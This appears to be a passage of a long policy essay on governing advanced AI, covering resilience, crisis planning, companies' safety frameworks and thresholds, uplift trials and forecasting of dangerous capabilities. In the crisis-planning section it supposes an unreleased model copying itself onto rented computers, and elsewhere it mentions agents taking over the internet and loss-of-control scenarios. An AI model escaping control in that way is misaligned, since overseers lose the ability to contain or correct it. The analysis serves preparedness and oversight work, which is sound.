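Aschenbrenner's defenders can answer that the rivalry existed before he wrote about it. In September 2026, Trump gave a similar reason for rejecting a slowdown, although that doesn't show that the essay influenced him. National motives can also protect other countries. If the United States makes companies guard their models' weights against Chinese spies, the weights also become harder for criminals to steal.

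Even if the critics are right, there are alternatives besides ordinary politics. Some critics want governments to treat advanced AI as an emergency for all humanity, which might justify an international moratorium. According to Hobson (2023), in *Existential security*, Sears himself was largely positive about using the idea of security to make existential risks more urgent. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells prefer to move AI into conventional policymaking over time, but admit that competition between the major powers makes this difficult.

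### Resilience

The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made a fuller case for ordinary measures in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They expect AI to transform society over decades, as electricity did, because organisations adopt new tools slowly even when the tools improve quickly. That would give ordinary institutions time to adjust.

They recommend resilience, which means preparing before harm occurs so that society can limit the damage and recover. Their proposals include having governments require reports of harmful incidents, protect whistleblowers and help defenders use AI, for example to find software flaws before attackers do. They are wary of policies that try to keep powerful AI in a few hands, because these are hard to enforce, concentrate power and may leave people who rely on them with little other protection if a model gets out.

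Many of these measures are worth having whichever forecast is right. A hospital that can quickly restore its records from a backup is safer from hackers whether or not they use AI.

The argument about slow adoption is weaker for misuse. Most companies may take ten years to reorganise their work around AI, but one criminal group can start using a new model on the day it comes out. Resilience also depends on surviving the first attack, and a country can recover from stolen data much more easily than from an engineered pandemic.

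### Planning by what a government can do

Governments usually decide which crisis preparations to pay for by ranking dangers by likelihood and impact, then preparing for those at the top. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026) argues that this works badly for AI because experts disagree so widely about what will happen and when. The paper gives the example of Britain, where pandemic influenza topped the official list of risks from 2008 to 2020. The country's plans did not allow for people without symptoms spreading a disease, which turned out to be central to the coronavirus pandemic.

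The proposal, published in August 2026, would have governments ask what they need to be able to do across many possible crises. Suppose an unreleased model copies itself onto rented computers. Officials can work out who would notice, which agency would take charge and what legal powers it would need to shut the computers down, without estimating how likely the scenario is.

Here, "capability" means something a government can do, such as containing an AI system that is already in use. The researchers listed 65 such capabilities and planned to rate each one against 28 scenarios. The scenarios fall into four groups: loss of control over AI, extreme concentration of power, biological threats and cyberattacks. Within each group, they varied features such as whether anyone intended the harm, so that the scenarios would cover very different events. They wanted to avoid the narrow focus of an older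 American list of 15 planning scenarios, 12 of which involved terrorism.

For each pairing, a rater answers three yes-or-no questions. Would the capability help meet a need in this crisis? Could a competent government improvise it in time? Would the response fail without it? The rater then scores the capability's effectiveness and side effects from one to three.

So far, the team has tried this on only 13 of the 65 capabilities, and at most two people rated each one. They judged that governments would generally have to prepare all but one of the 13 in advance. In some scenarios where people lose control of an AI system, the response would fail if any one of 12 capabilities were missing. Existing institutions seemed better placed to deal with biological threats and cyberattacks.

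The ranking depended partly on what a government wants. Under most of the rules the team tried, mobilising institutions and acting jointly with other countries were the most valuable capabilities. When it counted only capabilities that could change the course of a crisis, containing AI systems already in use came first.

The ranking may well change, as Mengesha and colleagues acknowledge, because it rests on so few ratings, all by members of the research team. The practical advice, which needs less support, is to choose in advance which agency will lead in each kind of crisis and to check that officials have working contacts with AI companies and allied regulators. A government can do both cheaply through ordinary administration. The method doesn't cover when to use these preparations.

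### Whether failure can show in time

In Floyd's account, the duty to use emergency measures depends on evidence that ordinary ones have failed. For AI, many of the ordinary measures have only just begun. California's law on advanced AI has applied since January 2026, and the European Union's requirement to report serious incidents has applied since August. New York's RAISE Act, adopted in December 2025, does not apply until January 2027.

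If officials needed a year of data to judge the New York law, they would not have an answer until January 2028. Amodei estimates that AI agents could be capable of taking over the internet months before then. He may be wrong about the date, but if he is right, the results of such a trial would come too late to be useful.

The data could also be hard to interpret. A new reporting law will probably increase the number of known incidents at first, because companies will have started reporting them. A year without a disaster would be weak evidence of safety, since the space shuttle Challenger also flew safely several times before it was destroyed.

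Some failures would show up much sooner. A regulator that requires companies to protect their models' weights can hire experts to try to steal them. If the experts succeed within a week, the regulator learns that the protection has failed without waiting for a real theft. Regulators can test filters against dangerous requests in the same way, and can check within weeks whether a company reported an incident on time. Floyd's willingness to accept modelling in place of a trial suggests she could accept this kind of evidence too.

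But regulators may learn little about the next model by testing today's. If a developer releases a more capable model every three months and a thorough assessment takes four, the regulator will always be reporting on a model that the developer has already replaced. The regulator could keep up by testing each model before release, or by requiring the developer to delay the release until the assessment is finished.

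People can also disagree about what should follow a failed test. If thieves could steal a company's weights, the government might fine the company, inspect it more often or pass a stricter law, all within ordinary politics. Floyd says governments needn't invent new alternatives, but opponents of emergency action can nearly always suggest one more. A government could limit that argument by announcing, when it adopts a measure, which result would count as failure and by what date it will decide.

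## The case for deciding in advance what will trigger action

An if-then commitment is a promise to take a specified action if a specified condition is met. A dam's owner could make one by painting a mark on the wall and promising to open the sluices whenever the water reaches it. The owner would not have to forecast the rain, because the promise would hold whether the water reached the mark next week or never. People would not have to argue, as the water rose, about whether a flood was imminent.

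Some AI developers and governments also want to decide in advance what will trigger action on dangerous capabilities. Experts disagree about when AI will be able to design a new biological weapon, but they may still agree on what a developer should do if its model can. A sceptic gives up little by agreeing, since the developer has to do almost nothing if the capability never appears. Someone who expects the danger next year gets a commitment without first having to convince others of the timing.

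A commitment to act at a set threshold must leave enough time to act. If a dam's sluices take two days to open and the water can rise from the threshold to the top of the dam in one, the threshold is too high. Likewise, a developer that needs six months to build its safeguards must either predict a dangerous capability six months ahead or hold the model back until the safeguards are ready. Holding the model back requires no forecast, so these commitments depend heavily on the developer's willingness to wait.

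### From one company's policy to Seoul

Anthropic adopted this approach in September 2023, in the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy. A later announcement, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, explains the principle that if a model passed certain levels of ability, for example in biology, the company should introduce stricter safeguards against misuse and theft of the model's weights. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the company also committed to pausing development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level. OpenAI published the first version of its own policy, the Preparedness Framework, in December 2023.

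At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 AI developers signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments (Jackson and colleagues). They agreed to set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable unless adequately reduced. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) counted 12 companies that had published safety frameworks after the summit.

### The parts of a safety framework

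A complete framework has six parts: a threat model, thresholds, tests, a margin of safety, safeguards and a decision-maker.

The threat model describes how someone could use an AI system to cause severe harm, or how the system could cause it by itself. The developer uses it to decide which capabilities to watch. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework Version 2* (2025), the company closely tracks a capability only if it could plausibly lead to severe harm, meaning thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI must also be able to measure the capability, and the harm must be one that people could not have caused in the same way with the tools of 2021. The harm must also be immediate or impossible to remedy. This last condition covers dangers that people have to prevent beforehand, but it excludes many slower ones. In the same version, OpenAI stopped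 tracking AI's ability to persuade people because it thought much of that problem needed a society-wide response.

OpenAI sets two thresholds for each capability it tracks. A model at the High level significantly increases an existing danger, while a model at the Critical level creates a new kind of danger.

Developers then test for signs that a model has reached a threshold. OpenAI decides beforehand which scores on its automated tests would suggest that, and it can follow up with slower studies by human experts. It treats the results as a minimum estimate of what the model can do, because users may later find ways to make it perform better.

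The margin of safety is the gap between when a developer acts and when the model becomes dangerous. Stelling and colleagues want thresholds to include one because dangerous capabilities could appear unexpectedly. Anthropic's first policy called for a sixfold buffer in effective compute, which is computing power adjusted for improvements in training methods. If a model would become dangerous at 60 units of effective compute, the company would have to be ready at 10. The buffer would give the company a year's warning if its effective compute grew sixfold each year, but only six months if it grew 36-fold.

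Anthropic dropped the fixed buffer in October 2024 and asked instead for informal estimates of how further development would affect a model's abilities. In a history of its policy, Anthropic (2026) admits that it had not designed its tests in one area to establish the buffer, because its methods could not confidently predict one. This is awkward because a developer most needs a buffer when it cannot predict what its next model will do.

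Safeguards are the "then" part of the commitment. If a model could help novices make biological weapons, Anthropic promises to filter out dangerous answers, check the trusted users it exempts from filtering, reward people who find ways around the filters, and protect the model from theft. OpenAI requires safeguards before it releases a model at the High level. At the Critical level it also requires them during development, because a thief or a careless employee could cause a disaster with an unreleased model.

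Someone also has to decide whether a model has reached a threshold and whether the safeguards are good enough, and OpenAI and Anthropic both make these judgments about their own models. At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group makes a recommendation, the company's leaders accept or reject it, and a committee of the board oversees them. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide. If they justify going ahead mainly by arguing that other companies' models already pose similar risks, they need approval from both the board and the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to represent the public interest.

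### Three companies' thresholds for biological weapons

Biology is a good subject for comparison because Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all have a threshold for it. Anthropic's is in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July. Anterola, Ball and colleagues quote Google DeepMind's in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026), from version 3.0 of the company's framework, dated September 2025. OpenAI's is in version 2 of its Preparedness Framework, dated April 2025, which the company said in August 2026 it was rewriting (Free Press Journal, *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*).

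| Company | Lower threshold | Higher threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (July 2026) | The model significantly helps people with basic technical training to make or obtain, and use, weapons that could cause catastrophic damage. | The model can replace the scarce experts whom a well-resourced team would otherwise need to develop and use a new weapon. |
| OpenAI (April 2025) | The model gives novices meaningful help in creating a known threat, compared with the tools of 2021. | The model enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or can make a biological threat from start to finish without human intervention. |
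| Google DeepMind (September 2025) | The model gives people with low to medium resources enough uplift to add expected harm "at severe scale". | None |

The lower thresholds describe roughly the same danger, but a model could cross one without crossing another. OpenAI's threshold is based on what a model can help a novice do. Google DeepMind's is based on how much harm that help would add, which also depends on how many people would try and how often they would succeed.

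The choice of baseline matters too. OpenAI compares a model with the tools available in 2021, before chatbots were in wide use. If it compared each model with the best one already on sale, every new release might add only a little uplift, and ten releases could together create a large danger without any single model crossing the threshold. For its higher threshold, Anthropic similarly uses a world with only the AI models of 2023 as its baseline.

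The companies differ most in what they promise to do at the higher threshold. OpenAI says it will halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards. Anthropic promises to extend its existing protections to more uses of the model, study the most worrying routes to a weapon and share recommendations with policymakers. It thinks the whole industry should also make models secure even against well-resourced attackers, but says it cannot commit to this alone.

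### Expected harm as a common scale

Anterola and colleagues propose a way to compare such thresholds. For each kind of attack, they calculate the expected annual harm by multiplying the number of attempts in a year by the chance that an attempt succeeds and by the harm each success does. They do this with and without AI, and the difference is the harm that AI adds. Adding up these differences for every kind of attack gives a total for the model.

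Suppose criminals attempt a certain attack 200 times a year, 0.5% of attempts succeed, and each success costs the victims $100 million. That is one success a year on average, so the expected harm is $100 million a year. With help from a new AI model, criminals make 300 attempts a year and 1% succeed. The expected harm rises by $200 million a year, to $300 million.

If the model had only led criminals to make more attempts, it would have added $50 million in harm. If it had only raised their success rate, it would have added $100 million. Doing both adds $200 million, more than the sum of the two, because the extra attempts are also more likely to succeed. A company that tested only whether its model raised the success rate would miss half of the added harm in this example.

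The calculation also depends on how the developer releases the model. Anterola and colleagues multiply the added harm by a number for how easily attackers can use the model, with public access set at 1. The model in the example would add $20 million in harm if selling only to vetted customers lowered the number to 0.1, and $400 million if publishing the weights raised it to 2. A regulator with a $50 million limit could allow the sale to vetted customers but forbid public access and publication of the weights.

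Anterola and colleagues applied the method to hacking, starting from an estimate that cybercrime costs the world about $500 billion a year. They calculated that public access to a model as capable as Anthropic's Mythos Preview, from April 2026, would add about $68 billion. To keep the added cost below $1 billion, a figure taken from American state laws, the developer would have to cut attackers' effective access to about 1.5% of what the public would have.

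These figures are illustrations more than forecasts. The estimate for cybercrime could be anywhere from $100 billion to $1 trillion, and Anterola and colleagues chose many of the other inputs themselves. They also left out the help that AI gives to defenders. Almost three quarters of the added harm came from common crimes such as phishing, where they think defenders already make good use of AI. Without those crimes, the total was still about $18 billion. The conclusion that public access would cause more than $1 billion in harm is therefore much more reliable than the $68 billion figure, although it still depends on their assumptions about how AI changes the more skilled attacks.

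The paper's proposed minimum threshold for hacking uses a simpler test. A developer would have to add safeguards once its model could sometimes complete a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network within a fixed computing budget. No model had done so before 2026. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 both did in April of that year, three months before the paper appeared. The test could still hold companies to a common minimum, but it came too late to warn of that capability.

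### Why biology has no such number

Anterola and colleagues divided a biological attack into six stages, from planning it to avoiding detection, and multiplied together the probabilities of success at each stage. They did not propose a working threshold for biology because they found the evidence too limited.

A model may help a lot with one stage of an attack and still leave the attack unlikely to succeed. Suppose a group has a 50% chance of planning an attack correctly and a 1% chance of carrying out everything that follows. Its overall chance is 0.5%, and perfect advice on planning would raise it only to 1%. Researchers therefore need to estimate the chance of success at the practical stages, where most attempts would fail, to know how much a model adds to the danger.

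Researchers lack those estimates partly because sophisticated biological attacks are so rare that nobody can observe the usual number of attempts, the success rate or the harm. Experts can give their opinions, but there are no results to check them against. With hacking, police reports and insurance claims show how often attackers try and succeed, so researchers can correct a bad estimate.

Tests of AI models fill only part of the gap, because most cover planning and laboratory knowledge. In Anthropic trials that come closer to covering the whole process, people using Claude Opus 4 scored 1.82 times as high as people without it, and the figure for Opus 4.5 was 1.97. Anthropic then judged Opus 4.6 slightly less helpful than Opus 4.5. The trials were small and Anthropic gave no margins of error, so the differences between models may be due to chance. Outsiders also cannot repeat the trials.

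The practical stages may not stay difficult. Automated laboratories and specialised AI tools for biology may be making some of them easier. A group may also have several ways to get past an obstacle. If it has two independent ways, each with a 10% chance of working, its chance of getting past is 19%.

Anterola and colleagues suggest that a future threshold could be a doubling of an attacker's chance of success, with the increase coming mainly from the practical stages. A panel of experts would first have to estimate the chance of success at each stage. Until then, companies can use thresholds written in words, but outsiders cannot show that one company's wording is as strict as another's.

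### What Europe asks developers to anticipate

The European Union's AI Act places extra duties on companies whose general-purpose models pose what it calls systemic risk. Companies can show that they comply by signing a code of practice that the European Commission published in July 2025. Signatories must give the EU's AI Office a safety framework that meets the code's criteria.

The code turns several parts of the voluntary frameworks into requirements. A company has to define risk levels it can measure, including at least one its model has not yet reached, build in a safety margin, and describe the safeguards it would need at each level. It also has to estimate when its models will exceed the highest level they have reached so far. The estimate can be a range of dates or a set of probabilities, but the company has to explain its assumptions.

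If-then commitments are supposed to work without dates, but a company still has to estimate them because safeguards, like the repairs to the dam, take time. It has to start early enough to have the safeguards ready by the earliest date it expects to need them. Officials can also compare the estimate with what happens later.

Signatories must also estimate and model the risks using "state of the art" methods. Jackson and colleagues point out that the code does not define this term and that researchers have not agreed on which methods qualify. A company could therefore follow the code and still produce an estimate that many experts would reject.

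In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) published a separate document explaining how its practices fit the European code and a similar California law. Anthropic also uses separate documents to address legal requirements that go beyond its own policy. Anyone checking what a company has promised may therefore have to read more than its main framework.

### Vague and unequal promises

Many of the promises in these frameworks are hard to check. Stelling and colleagues scored the twelve frameworks on 65 criteria, drawn largely from practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%, with Anthropic highest at 34% and Cohere lowest at 8%. Every company scored below 25% for defining how much risk it would accept. Many companies used words such as "severe" without explaining how to measure them, or said that they "may consider" a pause.

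The scores are low partly because a young industry is being compared with much older ones. They also measure only what companies have written down, and companies may do more than that. But a company that adopted the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 54%, so the companies could have promised much more without inventing anything new.

Some laws may give companies a reason to stay vague. California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for each violation of the developer's own framework. A company can reduce its risk of being fined by promising less, unless the law also sets a minimum for what it must promise.

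Thresholds also vary widely between companies. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) compared thresholds for hacking. Magic, a small AI developer, defined its threshold partly by cost. Its model would reach the threshold if it made new software flaws at least ten times cheaper for an expert attacker to find. xAI had not yet set a threshold and relied on training its model to refuse harmful requests. Nvidia acknowledged the risk but had not set one either.

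These policy differences can matter more than the models' abilities. When GPT-5.5 completed the simulated network attack in two of ten attempts, OpenAI classified the model as High, which required safeguards. Mythos Preview succeeded in six of ten, but Anthropic's policy has no threshold for hacking, so the company could decide whether and how to respond.

Common minimum thresholds would reduce this problem and still let companies set stricter ones. They would also make it harder for a company to gain an advantage by promising less than its rivals.

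### Promises that depend on rivals

Competition has already changed the commitments. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (May 2025) still committed the company not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that kept the risks acceptable. Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026, arguing that if one developer paused while others carried on, the least careful companies would set the pace and the world could end up less safe.

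In its current policy, Anthropic makes two narrower promises to delay, both about models that could greatly speed up AI research. If Anthropic has such a model and a clear lead, it will delay as needed until it can make a strong case that it has contained the risk of catastrophe, or until it loses the lead. If all its competitors with such models have strong safety measures, it will delay as needed to match those measures. Neither promise applies when a careless rival is close behind. Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases too, but it does not promise to.

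OpenAI allows itself to weaken its safeguards if another developer releases a comparably dangerous system without similar protection. It must first confirm that this has happened, judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and announce it publicly. Its safeguards must also remain stronger than the other developer's. This last condition sets a minimum that falls whenever a more careless company enters the market.

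The argument about careless rivals has some merit, but making a commitment's trigger depend partly on rivals makes the commitment harder to apply. The company has to judge how good its competitors' models and safeguards are, probably without inside access, when it has a strong commercial reason to think badly of those competitors.

### Disputes over whether a model has crossed

Even a well-written threshold can leave doubt about whether a particular model has crossed it. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that its then-unreleased model Astra had reached the Critical level for hacking. On 1 September, it concluded in *Path to Astra* that the model had reached that level. A rule that applied only to confirmed crossings would have required no action during the more than three weeks between the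 two announcements.

A developer can treat a model as having crossed a capability threshold unless tests rule it out. Anthropic did this for biological weapons with Claude Opus 4 in 2025, and OpenAI did the same with GPT-5, although it had no definitive evidence that the model had reached its High level. This precaution works best when an unnecessary safeguard would do little harm. Unnecessary filters will inconvenience a few biologists, but halting development of a model that turns out to be safe could hurt a company far more, so its leaders have a stronger reason to insist on proof of danger first.

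Developers can also rewrite a threshold when a model comes close to it. Until May 2026, Anthropic's higher threshold for biology referred to a model that could "significantly help" expert-backed teams make weapons far more damaging than past catastrophes such as COVID-19. In April, the company acknowledged that, read literally, this wording already covered many models, but said this was not the danger it had in mind. It then replaced the wording with the present test of whether a model can stand in for scarce experts. The new test is clearer in some ways, and it also covers weapons only as damaging as COVID-19. But a model can help a team significantly without replacing an expert, so some models that met the old wording may not meet the new one.

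Anthropic has also revised its threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. In July 2026, the company clarified that the threshold would not be crossed if AI tools made research much faster but other sources of progress dried up and the overall pace stayed the same. This is a reasonable definition of what it wants to detect, but it means that AI could be doing much of the work of improving AI before the threshold required any action.

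Companies should be able to correct a badly written threshold, especially if they knew little about the danger when they wrote it. They would invite less suspicion if they kept applying the old wording to models they had already trained, or asked an outside body to approve the change.

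## Whether dangerous AI capabilities can be seen coming

The positions differ in how much they depend on good warning. Waiting until a danger is imminent is safe only if someone notices in time. A government that wants to act before the last effective moment has to estimate when that moment will come. If-then commitments need less forecasting, but they fail if the tests miss a dangerous capability. Supporters of precaution often doubt that a reliable warning will come at all, while people who would leave AI to ordinary politics tend to expect progress slow enough for institutions to keep up. Part of their disagreement is therefore factual, about how early anyone can tell that a dangerous capability is coming.

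### How evaluators test for a dangerous capability

Evaluators usually begin by splitting a harmful task into stages. For an attack on a company's network, these might run from studying the target to taking control of its computers. Evaluators can then see how far a model gets even if it never finishes. They can also study parts of a task that they could never try in full, such as making a biological weapon.

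They then test the model on each stage. Some tests are exam questions on virology or chemistry, while others give the model a computer and a goal. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) built the simulated 32-step network attack that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 completed in 2026. According to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, AISI studied more than 30 advanced systems over two years, including their abilities in hacking, chemistry and biology.

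A model may score poorly only because the test did not bring out its full ability. Testers therefore try different instructions, provide software tools, allow repeated attempts and use more computing, which researchers call elicitation. TechRadar's *Mythos enters the chat* reports that AISI let Mythos Preview process 100 million tokens (words or parts of words) in each attempt at the network attack, and expected it to do even better with more.

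People can miss what an AI model is already able to do. In 2026, an unreleased OpenAI model disproved a geometry conjecture that Paul Erdős had posed 80 years earlier. The Intrinsic Perspective's *But Dumbo could already fly?* recounts that a mathematician then got ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, which was already on sale, to reproduce the result. Knowing that a disproof existed may have helped, but the public model still had an ability that nobody had drawn out, and a dangerous ability could go unnoticed in the same way.

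Evaluators then compare the model with people, because a score of 60% means little until you know what experts score. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours for the 32-step attack. METR, an American non-profit that evaluates AI models, uses human working time as its main scale. It records how long skilled people take to do each task, then finds the task length at which a model succeeds in half of its attempts. It calls this length the model's time horizon.

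None of these tests measures what a person could do with the model's help. That requires an uplift trial, in which researchers give the model to some people but not others and have both groups attempt the same tasks.

### Novices in a laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest public trial of this kind. In the summer of 2025, researchers gave 153 people with little or no laboratory experience the use of a real biology laboratory for eight weeks. They randomly assigned 77 people to a group that could use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and the other 76 to a group that could use only the internet. The companies' usual filters for dangerous questions were off.

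Participants received safety training and a goal for each task, but no instructions. The three core tasks were growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus. Together they modelled the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. Staff judged the results without knowing which group a sample came from.

Four of the 77 people with AI completed all three core tasks (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%). This difference could easily be due to chance.

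The people with AI did get further before they failed. They were ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked, and 69% of them grew cells successfully, compared with 55% of the others. The models gave useful step-by-step instructions for growing cells, but they often suggested the wrong sequences and materials for DNA assembly. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because manual skills are easier to learn by watching someone.

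The trial found no significant difference, but so few people finished the core tasks that it could have missed a large effect. The researchers calculated that if AI had doubled the odds of finishing them, a trial of this size would have had only a 36% chance of detecting it. They later pooled the results of all the tasks in a statistical model and estimated that novices were 1.32 times as likely to finish the core tasks with AI, with a plausible range of 0.69 to 2.35. AI could therefore have reduced novices' chance of success or more than doubled it. Anterola and colleagues suggested a doubling as a future threshold for biology.

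The result is very different when the work can be done at a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) reports that AI raised novices' accuracy on biology problems of this kind from about 5% to over 17%, and often brought them near or above the level of human experts. Tests on a computer are also the cheapest and fastest to run. A company that relies on them will probably get its warning early, but it may overestimate what a novice could do at a laboratory bench.

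The trial does not show what newer models can do. Its participants mostly used models from the first half of 2025, and GPT-5 arrived only about two weeks before the end. Models have improved a great deal since then, and people have had more practice using them. Hong and colleagues caution against treating their result as a worst-case estimate. They supplied the laboratory and the materials, which a real attacker would have to find. They did not test trained biologists, who might be better at spotting a model's mistakes.

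Trials like this are also slow. The work ended in August 2025, and the paper appeared in February 2026, after the companies had released more capable models.

### Whether abilities appear suddenly

In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Jason Wei and colleagues described tasks, such as certain kinds of arithmetic, on which small models did no better than guessing and larger ones suddenly did well. They called an ability emergent if nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller models. If dangerous abilities emerge this way, a developer could test a series of models, find nothing dangerous, and then train a larger one that is.

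*Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, a 2023 reply by Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo at Stanford, argued that many of the jumps came from the way researchers scored the answers. Suppose a model has to give a five-digit answer and gets no credit unless every digit is right. If it gets each digit right 50% of the time, it will get the whole answer right about 3% of the time. At 70% per digit, the figure is 17%, and at 90% it is 59%. The model improves steadily on each digit, but its score stays low and then rises sharply. When the Stanford researchers gave partial credit, many of the jumps became smooth curves.

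This makes an ability easier to predict, but the jump is still real. A hacker who completes 31 of 32 steps has not taken over the network. If a model succeeds at each step 90% of the time and cannot retry, it will complete the whole attack about 3% of the time. That rises to 19% at 95% per step, and to 52% at 98%. A fairly small improvement in each step takes the model from almost harmless to dangerous. Someone who measured the individual steps would have seen the jump coming, which is a strong reason to test stages separately. In practice, models can often retry a failed step, so the real numbers would differ.

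In November 2026, OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, by chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, raised the same issue again. When developers train a model on a huge body of text, they measure how badly it predicts the next token. OpenAI tracks this error as log-perplexity, where lower is better. The model behind the original ChatGPT scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. Below 0.8, OpenAI saw powerful new abilities in hacking and mathematics, and a model at about 0.76 began solving open mathematical problems one after another.

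Pachocki stresses that nobody knew beforehand which abilities would appear at which score. He expects more to appear between 0.70 and 0.68 but doesn't know what they will be, and he says OpenAI "may not be testing for them today".

The Stanford researchers' point still holds, since a good measure of partial success at hacking might have shown the ability growing before it became useful. But evaluators can only build such a measure for an ability they have thought of, so OpenAI can track its models' general improvement quite precisely and still be surprised by what they can do.

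### Forecasting from trends

If an ability has grown at a steady rate, a forecaster can project the trend forward. METR's time horizons are the best-known example. METR first estimated that they doubled every seven months, and *METR Time Horizons* reports a later estimate of about three and a half months for recent models.

That revision leaves defenders less time to prepare. Suppose an attack would take an expert 160 hours, and the best model can handle tasks of 20 hours. That task length would have to double three times before a model could carry out the attack. Defenders would have 21 months at the old rate, but less than 11 at the new one.

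Forecasters have recently underestimated AI progress much more often than they have overestimated it. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Benjamin Todd (2026) compared 18 months of predictions, including his own, with what happened. In August 2025, he estimated that AI would score 32% by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030 on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. He was more optimistic about AI than most of the panel he belonged to, but models reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026.

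His other examples include a programming test on which he had predicted that models would score 23% by the end of 2026. They scored 53% a year before that date. METR's stricter time horizon, which requires success 80% of the time, reached three hours in April 2026, while most forecasters had expected it to do so by the end of the year. In a December 2024 survey, more than 1,000 AI researchers estimated when AI would solve a famous open mathematics problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize Problems. Their median answer was about 2054, but by Todd's account, AI seems to have solved one in September 2026.

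Todd found that the general public and superforecasters, people with excellent records on geopolitical questions, did worst. AI experts did better but still expected progress to be slower than it was. The leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. Todd says you would have done pretty well by assuming that whatever they promised in six months would take six to eighteen.

He gives two reasons for his mistakes. Progress had sped up in 2024, and he didn't know whether the faster trend would last, so he often guessed halfway between the old rate and the new one. He also misread low scores. If a model's score doubles every six months, it can go from 2% to 32% in two years. Someone who sees it rise from 2% to 4% and expects another two points every six months will predict 10%.

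The forecasting record is a little less bad than the number of misses suggests. Many of the forecasts depended on whether the faster trend would last, so one error was counted many times. Todd also chose which predictions to review. Forecasters were right about some things, including that AI would not yet have large effects on employment or economic output.

For the laboratory trial, by contrast, both forecasts were far too high. Before it began, experts and superforecasters predicted that 12% of the novices without AI and 27% of those with it would complete the core tasks. People may underestimate AI on tasks it can do entirely on a computer and overestimate how much it helps with manual work, though one trial is weak evidence for that.

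Ramez Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that the popular trend lines mislead in a different way, because benchmarks favour tidy tasks that a computer can mark, while real work is messier. In data from inside OpenAI and Google, he finds that the tasks AI can handle are much shorter than METR's chart suggests. He adds that at OpenAI, the length of real tasks that AI could complete reliably grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than the forecasts implied.

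If Naam is right, a dangerous ability may arrive later than an extrapolation predicts. But his argument is weaker for hacking than for, say, managing a research project. A hacker often has a clear goal and can tell at once whether an attempt has worked, so hacking resembles a benchmark more than most jobs do.

### Whether progress sped up in 2026

OpenAI published the log-perplexity of 13 models along with Pachocki's essay. In an analysis for METR, *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) found that log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after February 2026, roughly seven times as fast. Going from 0.76 to 0.70, where Pachocki expects new abilities, would take almost three years at the old rate and less than five months at the new one.

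Whether the new rate will last depends on what caused it. The LessWrong user gw, in *gw's Shortform* (2026), suggests that OpenAI had failed to scale up this part of training for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of research all at once. If so, much of the acceleration is catch-up and should fade. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reports that the philosopher Toby Ord worries that the apparent acceleration comes from how OpenAI measured progress. Mowshowitz doubts this but thinks it possible.

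Mowshowitz also points out that the score hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which was released almost three years later. Models became much more capable during that time, mainly because companies trained them to reason through problems before answering, which the score does not measure. A regulator watching only this score would have missed most of the progress.

Two indexes that combine many tests of ability stayed on trend while log-perplexity did not. *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), an article on the Swedish news site Techkoll, describes a METR note of 5 December 2026 about this mismatch. METR's tentative explanation is that models differ in how much they gain from writing longer answers.

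METR investigated Anthropic from the inside and estimated that its models' abilities were improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. It thought most of the speed-up probably came from AI helping with the research. Mowshowitz notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration.

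*nostalgebraist's Shortform*, by a pseudonymous writer, interprets the figures differently. OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when the company introduced models trained to reason. Anthropic's did so in late 2025. Perhaps Anthropic was getting the same one-off benefit a year later, and coding assistants contributed little. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* also dates an acceleration to the arrival of reasoning models, although one of its four measures showed none.

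These explanations lead to different forecasts. A one-off improvement raises the rate of progress once. But if AI is speeding up AI research, each generation could shorten the time to the next, and estimates of warning time would go out of date faster and faster. The experts disagree about what happened in the past year even with good data, so nobody should plan on a single date for the next dangerous capability.

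### Whether Mythos Preview was on trend

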